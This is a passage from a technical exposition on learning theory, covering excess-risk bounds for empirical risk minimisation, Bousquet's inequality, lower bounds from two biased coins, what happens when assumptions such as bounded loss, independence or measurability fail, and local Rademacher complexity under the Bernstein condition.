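Bartlett and Mendelson show that the learner need not average over the random signs, since the score from a single draw also concentrates around the complexity. For the 0–1 loss, one run of ERM on random labels is therefore enough to estimate the complexity term. With ½ subtracted from every loss, the estimate is 1 minus twice the lowest training error on those labels, and the confidence term is still 0.054. If the lowest such error among 1,000 unrelated classifiers is 0.484, the estimate is 0.032 and the limit on the excess risk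 is 0.086.

This is worse than the 0.062 from counting the classifiers. With a confidence term of 0.054, observing the complexity of this class improves the bound only if the observed complexity term is below about 0.007, which requires the classifiers to agree on nearly all inputs. Observing the complexity can help more when the general limit is loose. For linear classifiers with ten features, the VC dimension limits the complexity term to 0.131 at n = 10,000, so any observed value below about 0.10 gives a better bound.

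Bartlett and Mendelson describe the best fit as hard to compute for the interesting classes. An approximate solution may also make the bound false, because an optimiser that misses the best fit underestimates the complexity.

### A class with one member

If H contains a single predictor, ERM returns it, so the excess risk is zero. The complexity term is also zero, but the confidence term remains, and for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the bound still allows an excess risk of 0.024.

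All of this is slack in the proof. With one predictor h, G is L(h) − L̂(h) and the other part of Φ is L̂(h) − L(h), so Φ is zero on every sample. The proof allows each example to change Φ by up to 2B/n, but here Φ never changes. Markov's inequality gives the right answer because a non-negative quantity with mean at most zero must be zero.

The bound on the generalisation gap also keeps its confidence term when H has one member, and there the term is needed because the training error still varies from sample to sample. For a classifier with a risk of 0.5, the standard deviation of the training error is 0.005 at n = 10,000. The training error falls more than about 0.008 below the risk on 5% of samples, and the bound allows a gap of 0.012.

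The same slack appears, to a lesser degree, with two predictors whose losses are nearly identical. Φ depends only on the differences between the loss of h* and the losses of the other predictors, so it can hardly vary if those differences are almost always zero, but McDiarmid's inequality does not take this into account.

### Bousquet's inequality

In the 1990s, Michel Talagrand proved a concentration inequality for suprema that takes variance into account. Bousquet (2002), in *A Bennett concentration inequality and its application to suprema of empirical processes*, found a version with sharp constants. Take a countable class of functions, each with variance at most σ² and never more than b above its own mean. Let U be the largest amount, over the class, by which a function's average on the sample exceeds its mean. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

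U ≤ E U + √(2(σ² + 2b·E U)·ln(1/δ)/n) + b·ln(1/δ)/(3n).

- E U is the average of the supremum, and the only part that measures the class as a whole.
- σ² is the largest variance of any single function. Adding more functions with the same variance does not increase it.
- 2b·E U allows for the fact that the sample also determines which function attains the supremum. In the proof, Bousquet leaves out one example at a time and shows that the resulting drops in n·U add up to at most n·U itself. A small supremum therefore cannot be sensitive to many examples.
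- b·ln(1/δ)/(3n) covers rare large values, which can matter even when the variance is tiny.

For a class with one function, E U is zero and the bound reduces to a classical inequality for averages. A companion result by Klein and Rio, which Wu and Yang quote, limits how far U can fall below its mean. The limit is the same square root plus b·ln(1/δ)/n. Together, the two bounds show that for bounded functions the supremum is close to its mean on most samples.

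To apply the inequality to ERM, we use the loss differences ℓ_{h*} − ℓ_h for h in H as the functions. Then U is Φ and E U is at most 2·Rad_n. In the worst case, the loss differences have variance B² and b is 2B. The part of the bound that depends on δ is then 0.026 for the 1,000 classifiers, slightly more than the 0.024 from McDiarmid's inequality, so Bousquet's inequality doesn't help without a tighter bound on the variance.

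Now suppose the 1,000 classifiers all agree except on a set of inputs with probability 1%. Then σ² is at most 0.01, b is about 1, and the complexity term is at most 0.0037. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the part that depends on δ falls to 0.0033, and the excess risk is at most 0.007. McDiarmid's inequality would give a bound of 0.028, which is useless because classifiers that agree on 99% of inputs cannot differ in risk by more than 0.01.

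The effect on the rate is easier to see after separating σ² from E U. Since 2√(xy) ≤ x + y for non-negative x and y, Bousquet's inequality implies

U ≤ 2·E U + √(2σ²·ln(1/δ)/n) + 4b·ln(1/δ)/(3n).

The middle term is proportional to σ. Once σ² is of order b²·ln(1/δ)/n or smaller, the terms that depend on δ are of order b·ln(1/δ)/n. For b = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.000001, the last term is 0.0018, compared with 0.053 for the original confidence term. The drawback is a factor of 2 in front of E U.

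The variance is seldom small across a whole class. Koltchinskii therefore applies the inequality only to predictors whose risk is already known to be close to L*, which helps if low excess risk implies that their losses are similar.

### Two nearly equal coins

Without a limit on the variance, no learner can avoid a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/n). Any class with at least two members contains two predictors that disagree on some input x. Let x be the only input that occurs, and let its label be 1 with probability either ½ + γ or ½ − γ. Choosing between the predictors then means deciding which of two biased coins produced the n labels. The wrong choice has an excess risk of 2γ under the 0–1 loss.

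ERM predicts the majority label. Any sequence with a majority of 1s is more likely to come from the coin that favours 1, so no other rule has a lower failure probability averaged over the two coins. If ERM fails with probability δ on each coin, every other learner fails with probability at least δ on at least one of them.

If a coin's probability of heads is either 0.508 or 0.492, the majority of 10,000 flips is wrong about 5% of the time, and the excess risk is then about 0.016. For a failure probability δ of one in a million, the two probabilities must be further apart, at about 0.524 and 0.476, and the excess risk is 0.048. No method could guarantee a smaller excess risk for this problem at these failure probabilities. The corresponding confidence terms, 0.024 and 0.053, are close to these minimums, especially for small δ. The three-term bound adds a complexity term of 0.008 for the two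 predictors.

Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, quote a general form of this limit from Anthony and Bartlett. For γ below 1/5 and δ at most about 0.046, every rule errs with probability greater than δ, averaged over the two coins, if

n < ln(1/(8δ))/(8γ²).

No learner can guarantee an excess risk below about √(ln(1/(8δ))/(2n)) at confidence 1 − δ. For small δ, this is roughly half the confidence term. Conversely, *Advice Coins for Classical and Quantum Computation* (2011) states that on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² flips are enough to tell a fair coin from one whose probability of heads differs by ε, provided that one can count the heads.

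Bousquet's inequality is consistent with this limit. The two predictors' losses differ by 1 on every example, and the sign of the difference depends on the label, so the variance of the difference is nearly as large as it can be.

The hardest pair of coins depends on n, because the difference between their biases must shrink like 1/√n. For a fixed pair, ERM soon does much better than this worst case. With biases of 0.51 and 0.49, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time after 10,000 flips and less than once in a billion after 100,000. Hanneke and Moran prove that, for any fixed distribution and any class of N classifiers, the expected excess risk of ERM is at most 2N·e^(−nε²/2), where ε is the difference between the lowest risk in the class and the next lowest. They also show that no learner can improve on an exponential rate for every distribution if the class has at least two members.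 But a learner who does not know ε cannot tell from this bound how many examples are enough.

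## What the bound assumes, and what happens when an assumption fails

The three-term bound rests on six assumptions. The loss has an upper limit. The examples are independent, and they come from the same distribution as the cases the predictor will be used on later. The learner fixes H before seeing the sample and finds an exact minimiser of the empirical risk. The events in the proof have well-defined probabilities. Breaking some of these assumptions only loosens the bound, but breaking others can make it badly wrong.

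### Bounded loss

McDiarmid's inequality requires a limit on how much one example can change the average loss. Without one, a large loss too rare to appear in the sample can account for most of the risk.

Suppose H contains two predictors, A and C. A has a small positive loss a on every example. C has loss M with probability 1/(2n) and loss 0 otherwise, so its risk is M/(2n). C has no loss on any of the n training examples with probability (1 − 1/(2n))^n, or about 0.61. ERM then picks C because its empirical risk is 0, and the excess risk is M/(2n) − a when M/(2n) > a. With n = 10,000, a = 0.01 and M = 1,000,000, ERM picks C in about six samples in ten, although C has a risk of 50 and A has a risk of 0.01. Raising M increases the excess risk without limit but doesn't change the losses observed in those samples.

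The bound still holds here with B = M, but its confidence term is about 24,000 for δ = 0.05. If M and the probability of a loss of M are fixed, a large enough sample will reveal the problem, but no single sample size is large enough for every distribution.

Other learners face the same difficulty. Suppose one of two predictors has loss M with probability 1/(2n) and zero loss otherwise, the other always has zero loss, and the learner does not know which is which. On about 61% of samples, both predictors have zero loss throughout, and the learner can only guess. In at least one of the two possible cases, it guesses wrong on at least half of these samples, so its excess risk is M/(2n) on at least 30% of all samples.

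Two of the most common losses have no upper limit. The squared loss (y − h(x))² is unbounded whenever y is, for example when y contains Gaussian noise. The logarithmic loss, or cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the correct label. It is 0.7 for a probability of 0.5, 6.9 for a probability of 0.001, and infinite for a probability of 0.

*Clipping* the predictions often makes an unbounded loss bounded. If a classifier's probabilities must stay between 0.001 and 0.999, the logarithmic loss is at most 6.9. Clipping raises the loss on any example by at most about 0.001, so it raises the minimum risk L* by no more than that. However, the confidence term is then 0.17 at n = 10,000, about seven times the one for the 0–1 loss. For squared loss with targets in a known interval, clipping predictions to that interval never raises the loss. Clipping predictions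 does not help if the targets are unbounded.

Clipping the loss is less safe than clipping the predictions. If every loss above 1 counts as 1, predictor C has a clipped risk of 1/(2n), and by that measure it is the right choice for ERM. The bound then holds for the clipped loss but gives no information about the actual risk, which is 50.

Another repair is to assume that large losses are rare enough. Limiting the variance to 1 would limit M to about 141 in the example, and the risk of C to 0.007. But a variance limit gives poor protection at high confidence. A predictor that loses 100,000 with probability 10^(−10), and 0 otherwise, has variance 1 and a risk of only 0.00001. About one in a million samples of size 10,000 contains such a loss, and the predictor's empirical risk is then at least 10. On those samples ERM selects another predictor that always loses 9, so the excess risk is about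 9. By comparison, the confidence term at δ = 0.000001 is 0.053 for losses between 0 and 1.

Wu and Yang therefore use stronger conditions. A loss is *exponentially integrable* if E e^(λ·loss) is finite for some λ > 0, and *Gaussian integrable* if E e^(λ·loss²) is finite for some λ > 0. With Gaussian noise, the squared error typically satisfies the first condition and the absolute error the second. As an example of the first condition, if E e^(loss) is at most 2, then M is at most ln(2n + 1), which is 9.9 for n = 10,000, and the risk of C is at most 0.0005.

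Wu and Yang show that if a single limit of this exponential kind holds for every loss in the class, the expected uniform deviation is still of order √((1 + d_B)/n), where d_B is the box dimension. The excess risk of ERM is at most twice the uniform deviation, so the 1/√n rate still holds. However, their high-probability bound grows faster as δ shrinks than the three-term bound does, because ln(2/δ) multiplies the whole bound, including the complexity term. This factor is 3.7 for δ = 0.05 and 14.5 for δ = 0.000001, whereas the three-term bound only adds a term that grows like √ln(1/δ).

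Wu and Yang's lower bound on L* weakens much less. If the loss of h* is Gaussian integrable with variance σ², the allowance for an unlucky sample is σ·√(2 ln(1/δ)/n) plus a correction of order (ln(1/δ)/n)^(3/4). The main term depends on the variance rather than on any maximum. For tails heavier than exponential, they point to an inequality by Adamczak, which covers tails that fall like e^(−r^α) with α below 1.

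### Independence

If a data set contains each of 100 emails 100 times, n is 10,000, but every classifier has the same training error on it as on the 100 distinct emails. In general, repeating each example k times leaves n/k informative points.

Suppose one classifier has a risk of 0.40 and 999 others guess at random. With 10,000 independent examples, the best guesser typically has a training error of 0.484, and ERM picks the good classifier. With 100 independent examples, each repeated 100 times, the best guesser's training error is typically about 0.34, and ERM picks a guesser, with an excess risk of 0.10, on more than 80% of samples. Putting n = 10,000 into the bound would wrongly limit the excess risk to 0.062 with 95% confidence. The correct value, n = 100, gives a limit of 0.62.

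Real data seldom contain exact copies, but neighbouring observations in a time series often resemble each other. This dependence is usually measured by the *β-mixing coefficient* β(k). Knowing the series up to some moment can change the probabilities of events k or more steps later, and β(k) is the largest such change for each possible past, averaged over pasts. The series is β-mixing if β(k) tends to zero as k grows.

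Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, extended the Rademacher bounds to such series with a blocking technique due to Bin Yu (1994):

1. Cut the series into 2μ blocks of a consecutive examples each, so n = 2aμ.
2. Consider every other block. Neighbours among these μ blocks are a steps apart, so they are nearly independent.
3. Replace them with truly independent blocks. This changes the probability of any event by at most (μ − 1)·β(a).
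4. Apply McDiarmid's inequality and symmetrisation, treating each block as one example.
5. Do the same for the blocks left out, which doubles the failure probability.

For a series whose distribution does not change over time, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + 2·Rad_μ(loss class) + B·√(ln(2/δ′)/(2μ)), where δ′ = δ − 2(μ − 1)·β(a).

Here Rad_μ is the complexity on μ independent examples. The number of blocks replaces the number of examples, and part of δ now covers the remaining dependence between blocks. Longer blocks reduce that part of δ but leave fewer blocks.

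Suppose emails come from two sources, and each email has the same source as the one before with probability 0.75. Given the sources, the emails are independent. The dependence halves with every step, and β(k) is at most 2^(−(k+1)). This is consistent with the general rule for Markov chains that *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses. With n = 10,000 and blocks of 20, μ is 250 and δ′ is almost equal to δ. For 1,000 classifiers and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap between risk and training error is 0.32, compared with 0.05 for independent examples.

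Much of this increase comes from the method. For a single classifier, this amount of dependence at most triples the variance of the training error, so the sample is equivalent to at least 3,300 independent examples rather than 250. *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition* (2019) criticises thinning the sample and gives bounds that need far fewer examples. These bounds apply under Dobrushin's condition, which requires the total influence of all other examples on any one example to be small enough.

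How much blocking costs depends on how fast the dependence fades. If it fades exponentially, blocks of length proportional to ln n are enough, and *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) obtains an effective sample size of order n/ln n. Slower decay is more expensive. Amorino, Brownlees and Ghosh (2025), in *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data*, study ERM with squared loss when β(k) falls like k^(−ζ) for some ζ above 4. They allow unbounded data with Gaussian-like tails. The excess risk is of order √(ln m/m), with an effective sample size of

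m = n^((ζ−4)/(ζ+2)).

For ζ = 10, the effective sample size m is √n, so 10,000 observations count as 100 and a million count as 1,000. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 13/m, which is 87% for 10,000 observations, and it contains an unspecified constant.

Dependence between observations worsens the error rate in some problems but not in others. According to *Minimax Optimality and Spectral Routing for Majority-Vote Ensembles under Markov Dependence* (2026), Nagaraj and colleagues proved in 2020 that ERM for least squares on Markov data can lose a factor equal to the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the chain's state is nearly independent of where it started. Ziemann and Tu showed in 2022 that certain least-squares estimators nevertheless match the rates for independent data once the sample is large enough. *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* proposes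 another kind of bound to avoid multiplying the sample size by the mixing time. No such result can hold for every dependent series, since 100 copies of an email contain no more information than one.

Two other repairs replace the complexity of the class. *Stability Bound for Stationary Phi-mixing and Beta-mixing Processes* (2008) relies on how little a learner's output changes when one training example changes. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009) bounds the average risk of a predictor drawn at random from a distribution that the learner chooses, and argues that such bounds are more likely to give useful numbers than those based on Rademacher complexity.

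Even if the bound is repaired, L(h) may not be the quantity a forecaster wants. Amorino and colleagues define risk on a fresh observation independent of the whole sample. The next value in a series depends on the latest ones, so its expected loss given the recent past can differ from L(h).

### The same distribution in training and use

The risk L(h) refers to the distribution that produced the sample. If later cases follow another distribution, let L_Q(h) be the risk of h on them, L*_Q the lowest such risk in H, and Δ the largest difference between L_Q(h) and L(h) over H. Moving from one risk to the other costs at most Δ for ĥ and at most Δ for the best predictor on the new cases. Therefore

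L_Q(ĥ) − L*_Q ≤ [L(ĥ) − L*] + 2Δ.

The three-term bound limits the bracketed expression but not Δ, which does not shrink as n grows. If 5% of the new cases come from a new source and the rest are as before, each 0–1 risk changes by at most 0.05, so Δ is at most 0.10.

Larger shifts can reverse the ranking of the predictors. Suppose 90% of the training emails are in English, and H contains two classifiers, one that is right only on English emails and one that is right only on the others. Their risks are 0.10 and 0.90, and with enough data ERM almost always picks the English one. If only 10% of later emails are in English, that choice has an excess risk of 0.80, however large the training set was.

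When the learner knows how the distribution has changed, it can weight each training loss by the input's frequency in the new cases divided by its frequency in training. In the example, emails in other languages get a weight of 9 and English ones a weight of 1/9. The expected weighted loss then equals L_Q(h), and ERM picks the right classifier. But the weighted loss can be as large as 9, so the confidence term at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 rises from 0.024 to 0.22. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* concludes that its bounds cannot avoid this factor, however simple the class. If the new cases include inputs that never occur in training, no finite weight can correct for their absence. van der Laan adds that if the learner has to estimate the weights from data, the bound must also include the effect of the estimation error.

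For time series whose distribution drifts, Kuznetsov and Mohri's *Generalization Bounds for Time Series Prediction with Non-stationary Processes* gives bounds that use mixing coefficients to account for dependence and a discrepancy between the training and target distributions to account for drift. The later journal version tightens these bounds for series that approach stationarity over time and adds bounds for unbounded losses.

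### A class fixed in advance

A learner who chooses H after seeing the sample can make the complexity term zero. Suppose half of all emails are spam, and the learner builds a classifier that memorises the label of every training email and labels any new email as spam. The learner then defines H to contain only this classifier. The complexity is zero because H has one member, and the training error is also zero. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the generalisation gap would limit the risk to 0.012, but the true risk is about 0.5.

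The excess-risk bound still holds here, but only because L* is the memoriser's own risk. It fails once the class contains a better classifier. If we add one with risk 0.10, ERM still picks the memoriser, because the memoriser has zero training error, and the excess risk is 0.40. For two classifiers fixed in advance, the bound would be 0.036.

In practice the choice is usually less blatant. An analyst may try 20 sets of features, with 1,000 classifiers for each, and then present the set with the lowest training error as if it had been planned from the start. A correct calculation counts all 20,000 classifiers that could have been selected, which raises the limit on the complexity term only from 0.037 to 0.045. Correcting for the choice therefore loosens the bound only slightly if the analyst can list the alternatives, and structural risk minimisation extends the correction to infinitely many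 classes.

If nobody can list the alternatives, the learner can split the sample in half, choose H by any method using one half, and run ERM on the other. H then does not depend on the second half, so the bound applies there. With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, splitting raises the bound on the excess risk from 0.062 to 0.087.

### Exact minimisation

If the learner finds only an approximate minimiser, with an empirical risk within ε of the lowest possible, the bound increases by ε. For example, stopping at a training error of 0.12 when 0.09 was possible adds 0.03 to the bound.

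Usually ε is unknown, but it is at most the training error that the learner has reached, because no training error can be negative. A training error of 0.01 therefore guarantees that ε is at most 0.01, but a training error of 0.30 could be either the minimum over H or the result of a failed optimisation. The bound on the generalisation gap does not depend on ε, because it holds for every predictor in H.

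Minimising a different loss exactly can still leave ε large. Because the 0–1 loss is hard to minimise, classifiers usually minimise a smooth one, such as the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−y·h(x))) with labels +1 and −1. Let H contain the predictors h(x) = wx, which classify by the sign of wx. Suppose 99% of the training examples have x = 1 and label +1, while 1% have x = 200 and label −1. Any positive w gives a training error of 0.01. But the few examples at x = 200 have so much influence on the logistic loss that its minimiser has a negative w and a training error of 0.99, so ε for the 0–1 loss is 0.98.

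### Measurability

The last assumption is the technical condition that the largest gap over H is *measurable*, since probabilities are defined only for measurable sets of samples. This is rarely an issue for a single predictor. But the set of samples where the largest gap exceeds a given value is the union of the sets where each predictor's gap exceeds it, and a union of uncountably many measurable sets need not be measurable.

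*A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (De Arruda Campos, Fernandes and de Oliveira Rodrigues, 2026) gives an example of a severe failure. It constructs an increasing family of subsets of [0, 1], each with probability zero, such that every measurable set containing their union Y has probability one. H consists of the two constant classifiers and, for each set in the family, the classifier that outputs 1 exactly on that set. Because the sets are nested, H has VC dimension 1.

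Let every correct label be 1. If all the sample points lie in Y, some set in the family contains them all, and the learner outputs the classifier that predicts 1 only on the first such set. This classifier makes no training errors, so it is an empirical risk minimiser. But the set has probability zero, so the classifier's risk is 1, while L* is 0. This happens at every sample size, on a collection of samples with *outer probability* one, meaning that no measurable set of probability below one contains the whole collection.

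Earlier examples of this kind relied on the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. The new example uses only the standard axioms, but it depends on the learner breaking ties in an unlucky way. De Arruda Campos and colleagues do not rule out that another learner would succeed on the same class.

Mild conditions exclude such cases. It is enough for the class to be countable or *universally separable*, meaning that every member is the pointwise limit of a sequence from one fixed countable subset. Threshold classifiers are universally separable because those with rational thresholds approximate all the others pointwise. *PAC learnability versus VC dimension* (2011) argues that every class arising in the theory or practice of learning is measurable in a strong enough sense.

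*Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) gives a sufficient condition that is easy to check for classifiers described by parameters, such as neural networks. The condition is that the output is a Borel measurable function of the parameters and the input together. Symmetrisation uses the event that some classifier does much worse on the ghost sample than on the real one. Under this condition, the event may still not be a Borel set, but it differs from one only by a set of probability zero, so its probability is well defined. Gupta proves this for the case where some member of H has zero risk, and checks the main results in Lean.

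Sonoda and colleagues had to settle the same question to verify the Rademacher bound in Lean, where no side condition can remain implicit. They write the theorem for functions with absolute value at most b. For losses between 0 and B, it states that

P(D ≥ 2·Rad_n(loss class) + ε) ≤ e^(−nε²/(2B²)),

where D is the two-sided uniform deviation and Rad_n has an absolute value inside the supremum. Equivalently, D is below 2·Rad_n + B·√(2 ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem does not mention ERM, but the excess risk is at most 2D on every sample. Subtracting B/2 from every loss first halves the confidence term. For the 1,000 classifiers with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the verified theorem then limits the excess risk to about 0.10, as in textbooks that use the two-sided deviation.

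The formal proof begins with countable classes. Lean's mathematical library already contains a proof that the supremum of countably many measurable functions is measurable. For uncountable classes, Sonoda and colleagues use the continuity of the losses in the parameters to show that the supremum over the whole class equals the supremum over a countable set of parameters that comes arbitrarily close to all the others. They prove this separately for the empirical complexity, its expectation and D.

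D needs the most care because it contains the risk L(h), which must also vary continuously with the parameters. This follows from the continuity of the loss on each example together with the common bound on the losses, which allows limits and expectations to be exchanged. Continuity alone would not guarantee it. Sonoda and colleagues could not find this set of conditions stated together in any standard text. Under the usual distance between parameters, the continuity assumption excludes the 0–1 loss of threshold classifiers, which jumps when a threshold passes a sample point, but universal separability covers that case.

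A statement about L(ĥ) also requires ĥ to depend measurably on the sample. Sonoda and colleagues describe an earlier Lean proof, by Tassarotti and others, that a simple learner for threshold classifiers succeeds. Textbooks assume that the learner's choice of classifier is measurable, but Tassarotti and others had to prove it.

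## Local complexity and faster rates

The three-term bound uses the complexity of all of H, including predictors that ERM almost never selects. In the earlier example with one good classifier and 999 random guessers, the guessers raise the complexity term even though ERM almost always picks the good classifier.

The remedy is to measure complexity only among predictors close to h*. By Bousquet's inequality, chance fluctuations are small when the loss differences ℓ_h − ℓ_{h*} have small variance, so h should count as close to h* only if the two have similar losses on most examples. Similar risk is not enough. In the problem of the two nearly equal coins, the predictors differ in risk by only 0.016 but disagree on every example. Local complexity therefore helps only when low excess risk implies that the losses of h and h* are similar.

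### The Bernstein condition

The *Bernstein condition* makes this requirement precise. It holds with exponent β, between 0 and 1, if there is a constant C such that every h in H satisfies

E(ℓ_h − ℓ_{h*})² ≤ C·(L(h) − L*)^β.

For binary classifiers under the 0–1 loss, the left-hand side is the probability that h and h* disagree. If C = 1, a classifier with an excess risk of 0.01 may disagree with h* on every input when β = 0, on at most 10% of inputs when β = ½, and on at most 1% when β = 1.

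The case β = 0 holds automatically for bounded losses, as Grünwald and Mehta (2017) point out in *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian–Rademacher–Shtarkov–MDL Complexity*. With losses between 0 and B, C = B² is always enough. The case β = 1 is the most favourable, but the size of C matters too. Any finite class with a single best predictor satisfies the condition with β = 1 and C equal to B² divided by the gap between the lowest and second-lowest risks. For the two coins, C is about 62, which is too large to help at n = 10,000.

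### When the condition holds

Squared loss satisfies the condition with β = 1 for every distribution if H is convex and bounded. A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Let f(x) be the mean of y given x. Expanding the squares gives

L(h) − L* = E(h − h*)² − 2·E[(h − h*)(f − h*)].

The last expectation cannot be positive. If it were, a small step from h* towards h would lower the risk. Since H is convex, that step would stay inside H, which contradicts h* having the lowest risk in H. Hence E(h − h*)² ≤ L(h) − L*. If predictions and targets never differ by more than 1, the slope of the squared loss is at most 2 in absolute value, so the square of the difference in losses is at most 4(h − h*)². The condition then holds with C = 4. Van der Laan gives the same argument for any Lipschitz loss whose risk curves upwards at least as fast as a quadratic.

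The 0–1 loss has no such curvature, so in classification the condition depends on the noise. Suppose h* is the Bayes classifier, and let η(x) again be the probability of label 1 at x. Disagreeing with h* at x adds |2η(x) − 1| to the risk there, so a classifier can disagree with h* on many inputs where η(x) is near 1/2 while adding little to the risk.

*Massart noise* excludes ambiguous inputs by requiring |2η(x) − 1| ≥ m everywhere, for some m > 0. The excess risk of h is then at least m times the probability that h disagrees with h*, so β = 1 and C = 1/m. If noise flips each label with probability 0.1, then m = 0.8 and C = 1.25.

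*Tsybakov noise* is the margin condition from the discussion of histogram classifiers, except that it also counts inputs with η(x) = ½. It requires the probability that |2η(x) − 1| ≤ t to be at most A·t^γ, for some constants A and γ > 0. If h and h* disagree with probability q, then they disagree on inputs with |2η(x) − 1| > t with probability at least q − A·t^γ. On each of these inputs, h's error probability exceeds that of h* by at least t, so the excess risk is at least t(q − A·t^γ). Choosing t so that A·t^γ = q/2 shows that q is at most a constant times the excess risk to the power β = γ/(1 + γ). For example, let x be uniform on [0, 1] with η(x) = x, so γ = 1. The best threshold is ½, and a threshold at ½ + s disagrees with it with probability s and has excess risk s², so the exponent is exactly ½.

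If the Bayes classifier is not in H, low noise does not guarantee the Bernstein condition. In the earlier four-corner example, noise flips each label with probability 0.1, but the best linear classifiers each get one corner wrong. Two of them that misclassify different corners have the same risk and disagree on half of all inputs, so the condition fails for every β above 0. Yet ERM has zero excess risk on almost every sample of 100 in that example, so the Bernstein condition is sufficient but not necessary for fast rates.

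### The circular argument for a finite class

Let H contain N predictors. For a fixed h, Bernstein's inequality limits how far the sample can favour h over h* by chance. Allotting each predictor a failure probability of δ/N gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H at once,

[L(h) − L*] − [L̂(h) − L̂(h*)] ≤ √(2·v_h·ln(N/δ)/n) + B·ln(N/δ)/(3n),

where v_h = E(ℓ_h − ℓ_{h*})². For ĥ the second bracket is not positive, so we can drop it. Write x for the excess risk of ĥ. With β = 1, the Bernstein condition gives v ≤ Cx for ĥ, and so

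x ≤ √(2Cx·ln(N/δ)/n) + B·ln(N/δ)/(3n).

The excess risk x now appears on both sides of the inequality, so we can substitute a bound on x back in to get a smaller one. For the 1,000 classifiers with n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and C = 1.25, we initially know only that v ≤ 1, which gives x ≤ 0.045. The Bernstein condition then gives v ≤ 0.056, which reduces the bound on x to 0.011. Further rounds give 0.0055 and 0.0040, and the sequence converges to 0.0031. The inequality holds for all predictors on the same event, so repeating the argument does not increase the failure probability beyond δ.

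Solving the inequality directly gives the same result. The square root is at most x/2 + C·ln(N/δ)/n, and hence

L(ĥ) ≤ L* + (2C + 2B/3)·ln(N/δ)/n.

This also limits the excess risk to about 0.0031, compared with 0.046 from a union bound without the Bernstein condition and 0.062 from the three-term bound. For other exponents β, the same algebra gives an excess-risk bound of order (ln(N/δ)/n)^(1/(2−β)). The table shows the leading term, (2C·ln(N/δ)/n)^(1/(2−β)), for C = 1.

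| β | Rate in n | Leading term at n = 10,000 | Extra data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−1/2) | 0.045 | 4 times as much |
| ½ | n^(−2/3) | 0.016 | 2.8 times as much |
| 1 | n^(−1) | 0.002 | twice as much |

### Local Rademacher complexity

An infinite class needs a different way to handle all predictors at once. Write g_h for the loss difference ℓ_h − ℓ_{h*}. The *star hull* of these differences consists of all functions α·g_h with α between 0 and 1. For β = 1, define

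ψ(r) = C·Rad_n{g in the star hull with E g² ≤ r}.

This is C times the *local Rademacher complexity* at radius r. Shrinking a function by a factor √(r′/r) keeps it in the star hull and reduces its mean square from r to r′, so ψ grows no faster than √r. Therefore ψ(r) is above r for small r and below r for large r, and the two are equal at exactly one positive point, the *fixed point* r*.

A scaling argument connects r* with ERM. Suppose that every function in the star hull with mean square at most r has a sample average at most r/(2C) below its expectation. If g = g_ĥ had a mean square s larger than r, we could multiply it by r/s. The scaled function would have mean square r²/s, which is below r, so its sample average would be at most r/(2C) below its expectation. Undoing the scaling, the sample average of g would be at most s/(2C) below E g. By the Bernstein condition, s/(2C) is at most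 half the excess risk. But g has a non-positive sample average, because ĥ has the lowest empirical risk, so the excess risk would be at most half of itself. The excess risk and s would then both be zero, which contradicts s > r. So s is at most r, the assumption applies to g directly, and the excess risk is at most r/(2C).

We still need to find a suitable r. Symmetrisation bounds the expected largest shortfall among functions with mean square at most r by 2ψ(r)/C, so apart from fluctuations we need ψ(r) ≤ r/4. Since ψ grows no faster than √r, r = 16r* is large enough. Bousquet's inequality bounds the fluctuations, which are small because these functions all have small variance.

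Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, carried this out with explicit constants. Their main theorem applies to every predictor in H. For any K > 1, it bounds the excess risk of h by K/(K − 1) times L̂(h) − L̂(h*), plus terms that depend on r* and δ. For ERM we can drop the first part and let K approach 1. In the notation used here, with probability at least 1 − δ,

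L(ĥ) ≤ L* + 6r*/C + (22B + 5C)·ln(1/δ)/n.

The part that depends on δ now shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. For the 1,000 classifiers with C = 1.25, the bound is roughly 0.02, which is smaller than the three-term bound but several times the 0.0031 from the direct calculation. Measuring complexity over the star hull gives a smaller constant. A version of the theorem that uses the loss differences alone has 704 in place of 6, and its first term would be above 1 in this example.

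For a class of VC dimension d, ψ(r) is of order C·√(r·d·ln(n/d)/n) near the fixed point. Setting this equal to r gives an r* of order C²·d·ln(n/d)/n and an excess risk of order C·d·ln(n/d)/n. For general β, Grünwald and Mehta's result gives

(d/n)^(1/(2−β)),

up to constants and logarithms. The logarithm can use up much of the gain. For linear classifiers with ten features and a million examples, √(d/n) is 0.0033. With the logarithm, and ignoring constants, the rate for β = ½ is 0.0025, which is hardly an improvement, but for β = 1 it is 0.00013.

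The condition improves the rate less for richer classes. If the logarithm of the covering number at distance u grows like u^(−2ρ), with ρ between 0 and 1, Grünwald and Mehta obtain a rate of n^(−1/(2−β+ρβ)) for ERM. With β = 1, the rate slows from about 1/n to about 1/√n as ρ increases from near 0 to near 1.

### Other forms of the fixed-point argument

Koltchinskii localises by excess risk instead of by variance. He first applies a concentration inequality to the whole class to show that ĥ belongs to the set of predictors with excess risk at most some r_1. Applying the inequality again to this smaller set gives a smaller r_2, and so on down to a fixed point. Each round uses a new event, so k rounds multiply the failure probability by k, but few rounds are usually enough. Bartlett and colleagues explain this in their own setting by showing that replacing r by ψ(r) reduces the ratio r/r* to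 at most its square root, so a starting value a thousand times too large is within 1% of r* after ten steps.

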